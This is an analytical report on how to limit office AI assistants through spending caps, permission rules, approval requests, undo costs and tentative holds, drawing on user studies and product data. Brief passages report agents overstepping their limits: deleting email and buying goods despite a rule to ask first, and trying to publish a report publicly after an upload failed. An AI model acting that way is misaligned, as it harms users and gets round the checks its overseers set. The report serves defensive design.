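A limit is more reliable if something other than the assistant enforces it. An assistant can lose an instruction to ask first from its memory, as apparently happened with Summer Yue's instruction when OpenClaw deleted her email. But without a password it can't log in, and with an empty card it can't buy anything, whether or not it remembers the rule. Operator bought eggs despite a rule that it ask for confirmation first, but it could not have done so through an account with no saved card.

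The common limits each leave something uncovered:

| Limit | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| $20 for each order | A $31 grocery bill | Ten wrong lunches at $15 each |
| A separate card holding $100 | Card payments beyond $100 | A no-show fee that a restaurant bills to the user |
| Read-only access | Sending, deleting and buying | A wrong price in a summary |
| A list of allowed shops | Orders from an unknown seller | 40 heads of garlic from the usual grocer |
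| Two hours of new commitments a week | An eight-hour presentation | An hour in the wrong meeting |

The weekly limit on hours, in the last row, is the least familiar. An employer who lets an assistant spend no more than $50 may still let it accept a presentation that takes $480 worth of time to prepare, because the calendar doesn't show what that time costs. A limit on hours would cover such commitments, provided the assistant counts preparation as well as the event itself.

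Using a second AI model to enforce the limits is convenient, but it lets some forbidden actions through. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) presents a program that sits between an agent and its tools. A language model reads each tool's name and description and decides whether it spends money, deletes something and so on. The program then applies the user's rule for that consequence: allow, ask or never. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped, and stopped 4% that they should have let through. Yan concludes that the language model is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

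Limits should also name the result the user wants to avoid, because an assistant that meets an obstacle may look for a way round it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic's automatic check blocked the attempt, but a rule that mentioned only the drive would not have covered it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, raises the same problem with clicking "deny", since the agent may be able to reach the same result another way.

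In Claude Code, an ordinary request isn't enough to permit some actions. The automatic check is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, and an employer can add rules that apply even when its staff ask for an exception. This suggests a sensible arrangement for an office assistant, in which the employer sets the outer limits and each user can tighten but not loosen them.

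### Do people read approval requests?

Asking users for permission protects them only if they read the request. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests they read a plan more critically than a request to run one command.

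To measure carelessness directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and had them work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced one approval request on the screen with a plainly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

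Anthropic used these results to justify making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had none of their own work at stake, which may have made them less careful than a real owner. Even so, other evidence supports the results. Of the 16 people recruited for a trial in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read such requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request had told the user too little.

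All of this concerns software work, but Yan's experiment is closer to office work. In August 2026, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including replies to invitations, an airport trip and some purchases. Eleven of the actions were part of the user's request. The other seven went beyond it, and included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

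One group had to approve every action, and its members allowed 40% of the seven unrequested ones. A second group saw only the actions that a model passed on to them, and they allowed 46% of the unrequested ones they saw. People in a third group first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They allowed 67% of the unrequested actions that were referred to them under those rules.

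People may welcome an action they did not request. All 31 people in the third group who were asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight did so, and many may have been glad of it. People in that group saw only the actions that their own rules sent to them, so the comparison with the other groups is not exact. But some of these approvals are hard to explain as considered choices. In 56 cases, participants had said before the day began that the assistant should never take a certain kind of action, and were then asked to approve one. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

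The rules people wrote gave so little protection because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. For private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked every unrequested action and nothing useful. Choosing "ask" was reasonable because they did not know in advance which requests would come, but it meant they had to rely on their attention later in the day. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, although the group with its own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions.

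Automatic checks can replace the user's approval only in some cases. A check can detect a command that would delete a database, because the danger is visible in the command, but it can't detect that the user doesn't want to give a talk in March unless he has said so somewhere the check has access to. Automatic checks therefore suit the hard limits, and questions to the user should be few enough that he still reads them.

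### What makes a request informative

Most requests for approval show very little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most common kind in current products is a raw command on a single line. A clear description of the next step can still leave out what is wrong with it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is the right recipient and the filename looks ordinary, but the agent had filled the file with the raw invoices several steps earlier.

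Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the request on 80 volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer made 12 decisions about email, documents and purchasing, and half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
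| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The best version of the approval request quoted the user's original instruction word for word, named the exact file and recipient, and explained in one place what the action would do given the earlier steps. Readers could check each claim. This version did better than the full log, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. The fuller versions improved on the short description by much more. Even with the best version, people still approved almost a quarter of the forbidden actions, and they did no better than with the log when the problem depended on a chain of several files.

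Longer requests are worth the time only for some decisions. Suppose the assistant has a 90% chance of being right, and users behave as they did in this experiment. For a $15 lunch, the short request is better. The fullest request prevents an average loss of about 46 cents compared with the short one, but it takes 17 seconds longer, which costs 28 cents at $1 a minute, and users would also turn down more good lunches, which costs about another 52 cents. For a $480 presentation, the fuller request prevents an average loss of almost $15, far more than the extra time costs.

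*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that an approval request should also show whether the user can recover from the action, and should carry a stronger warning or require a second confirmation if he can't. For an invitation to give a talk, an assistant might write: "Accept the talk on 12 March? You asked me to keep that week free. Preparation would take about eight hours. You can withdraw without trouble until 1 February." The user can then see the conflict without opening his calendar.

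### What undoing costs

How much an error costs depends on what the assistant can still undo. One click removes a tentative entry from the user's own calendar. Once an acceptance has reached the organiser, withdrawing it requires an apology, and doing so quickly costs about $30 at the earlier prices, compared with $480 for giving the talk. A restaurant can cancel an order before anyone starts cooking, but afterwards somebody has to pay for the meal. The assistant can put a cancelled meeting back in the calendar, but by then two of the attendees may have promised the hour to someone else.

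Weld and Etzioni proposed a second, weaker constraint for such cases, called "restore". The agent may change something while it works but should return it to its original state afterwards. A direct order overrides this constraint. Their agent first plans how to reach its goal, then adds steps to clean up.

They point out that this order of work can fail when the agent has two ways to reach the goal and picks the irreversible one, because cleaning up then comes too late. They found that this caused no trouble in the cases they studied, because most computer commands have an opposite. But sending a message has no opposite, and neither does cancelling a stranger's place on a gym's waiting list. An office assistant should therefore check whether it can reverse an action before choosing it. For example, to free an hour, it should release a tentative entry before changing a confirmed appointment.

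Undo also helps only if the user notices the error in time, so an undo button may do little unless the assistant also notifies the user. If the user catches a share u of the errors early and reversing each one costs U, the average cost of an error falls from C to uU + (1 − u)C. For the presentation, catching 90% of the errors early would reduce the average from $480 to $75, while catching half would reduce it only to $255.

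### Draft, hold, then commit

An assistant should start with the steps that are easiest to undo. It can begin with a draft, which affects nobody. If someone else might take the meeting time or restaurant table, it can make a temporary reservation that it can cancel for free. It should commit only when the user agrees, or when the reservation is about to expire and the rules allow the assistant to go ahead alone.

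A calendar hold that causes the user no trouble can still inconvenience others. An organiser who has pencilled someone in stops looking for another speaker, and a team that sees five tentative entries can't use any of those hours. The assistant should set an end date on each hold, tell the people affected when it will end, and release it as soon as the user says no.

Instead of asking for approval, the assistant can tell the user that it will order the salmon at eleven unless they object. Yan proposes a similar approach for reversible actions, in which the user can cancel during a short countdown or undo the action afterwards. Yan's experiment did not include the countdown, so its effect on real users is still unknown.

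At the prices used earlier, a notice makes sense for a lunch order but not for a presentation. Suppose the notice takes 20 seconds to read, the user catches 80% of wrong orders in time, and stopping one costs 50 cents. If the assistant has a 90% chance of being right about lunch, ordering silently costs $1.50 on average, asking costs $1, and ordering after a notice costs about 67 cents. For a presentation, with the same accuracy, accepting after a notice would cost more than $12 on average, even if each early withdrawal cost only $30. Asking would cost $1, as long as the user reads the question.

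The notice has to arrive early enough for the user to see it while cancelling is still free. Someone who checks his phone once an hour will probably miss a notice sent ten minutes before the kitchen starts cooking. A countdown of a few seconds helps only people already looking at the screen.

### Widening and withdrawing permission

Users who tire of answering the same question will want to let the assistant do more. The easiest way is usually an "always allow" button, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* considers the least safe of the common remedies over time, because it only ever adds to what the assistant may do. By June 2026, half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. Anthropic's automatic mode now ignores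 the broadest ones.

Narrow permissions are safer, and people will use them if offered the choice. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that offers to reuse an approval only within stated limits. Users granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often with this system as with an ordinary prompt. Yan suggests that an assistant could notice repeated approvals and propose a similar rule, such as letting it write to one particular colleague without asking but still requiring approval for messages to anyone new. An expiry date would make the user reconsider the rule occasionally.

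A long series of approvals is weak evidence that the assistant should have more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that practitioners became less careful over time and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry, so their approvals may reflect fatigue more than trust. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time, and its user approves every good proposal and half of the bad ones. He will approve 90% of its proposals, so its error rate will look like 10% when it is really 20%. Before widening a permission, he should count how many of the actions he approved he was happy with afterward.

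Users may also overreact to what they have just seen. In the early trial of Electric Elves, one user ended up handing over every decision and another handing over none, though two people are too few to show how trust usually recovers after a mistake. Users seldom have a reason to treat all decisions alike. If the assistant orders the wrong lunch, the user can go back to approving lunch orders and leave its permission to find meeting rooms unchanged.

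How much a user should restrict the assistant after a mistake depends on the cause. If his instruction was vague, he can rewrite it and carry on. If the assistant broke an explicit limit, he should remove its access until somebody has found out why, because the next breach may do more damage.

An assistant should tell the user before it changes how it behaves. Users of Electric Elves were unsettled when learning changed the behaviour of their assistant, Friday, without warning. People plan around what an assistant usually does, so even an improvement can surprise them. If a user has declined the last six Friday afternoon meetings, the assistant should propose a rule for declining them before following it, and keep the rule in a list where the user can delete it.

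### A decision table

The table applies these rules to the prices and error rates used throughout this report. An office with different prices should change the figures but can keep the steps in the same order.

| | Ordering lunch | Moving a meeting | Cancelling a meeting | Accepting a presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First step** | Draft the order and send a notice while cancelling is free | Ask as soon as the user seems likely to be late | Ask, and show who is coming and who may already be travelling | Draft a reply and hold the date |
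| **Acting alone** | After 45 lunches in a row without an error | One delay of 15 minutes | No | No |
| **Hard limits** | No allergens, listed restaurants only, $20 at most | Never into lunchtime, and no second delay without an answer | Never without a yes from the user or a deputy | Never without a yes from the user |
| **If nobody answers** | Order if the choice is at least 60% likely to be right | Delay once, then let the others start | Leave it in place and say that the user has not confirmed | Tell the organiser that the user has not decided |
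| **Undoing an error** | Cancel before the kitchen starts | Offer the old time again if everyone is still free | Apologise and rebook at once | Withdraw the same day |
| **Back to asking** | After a wrong order, or when the shop or the model changes | After a delay that the user would have refused | Always ask | Always ask |
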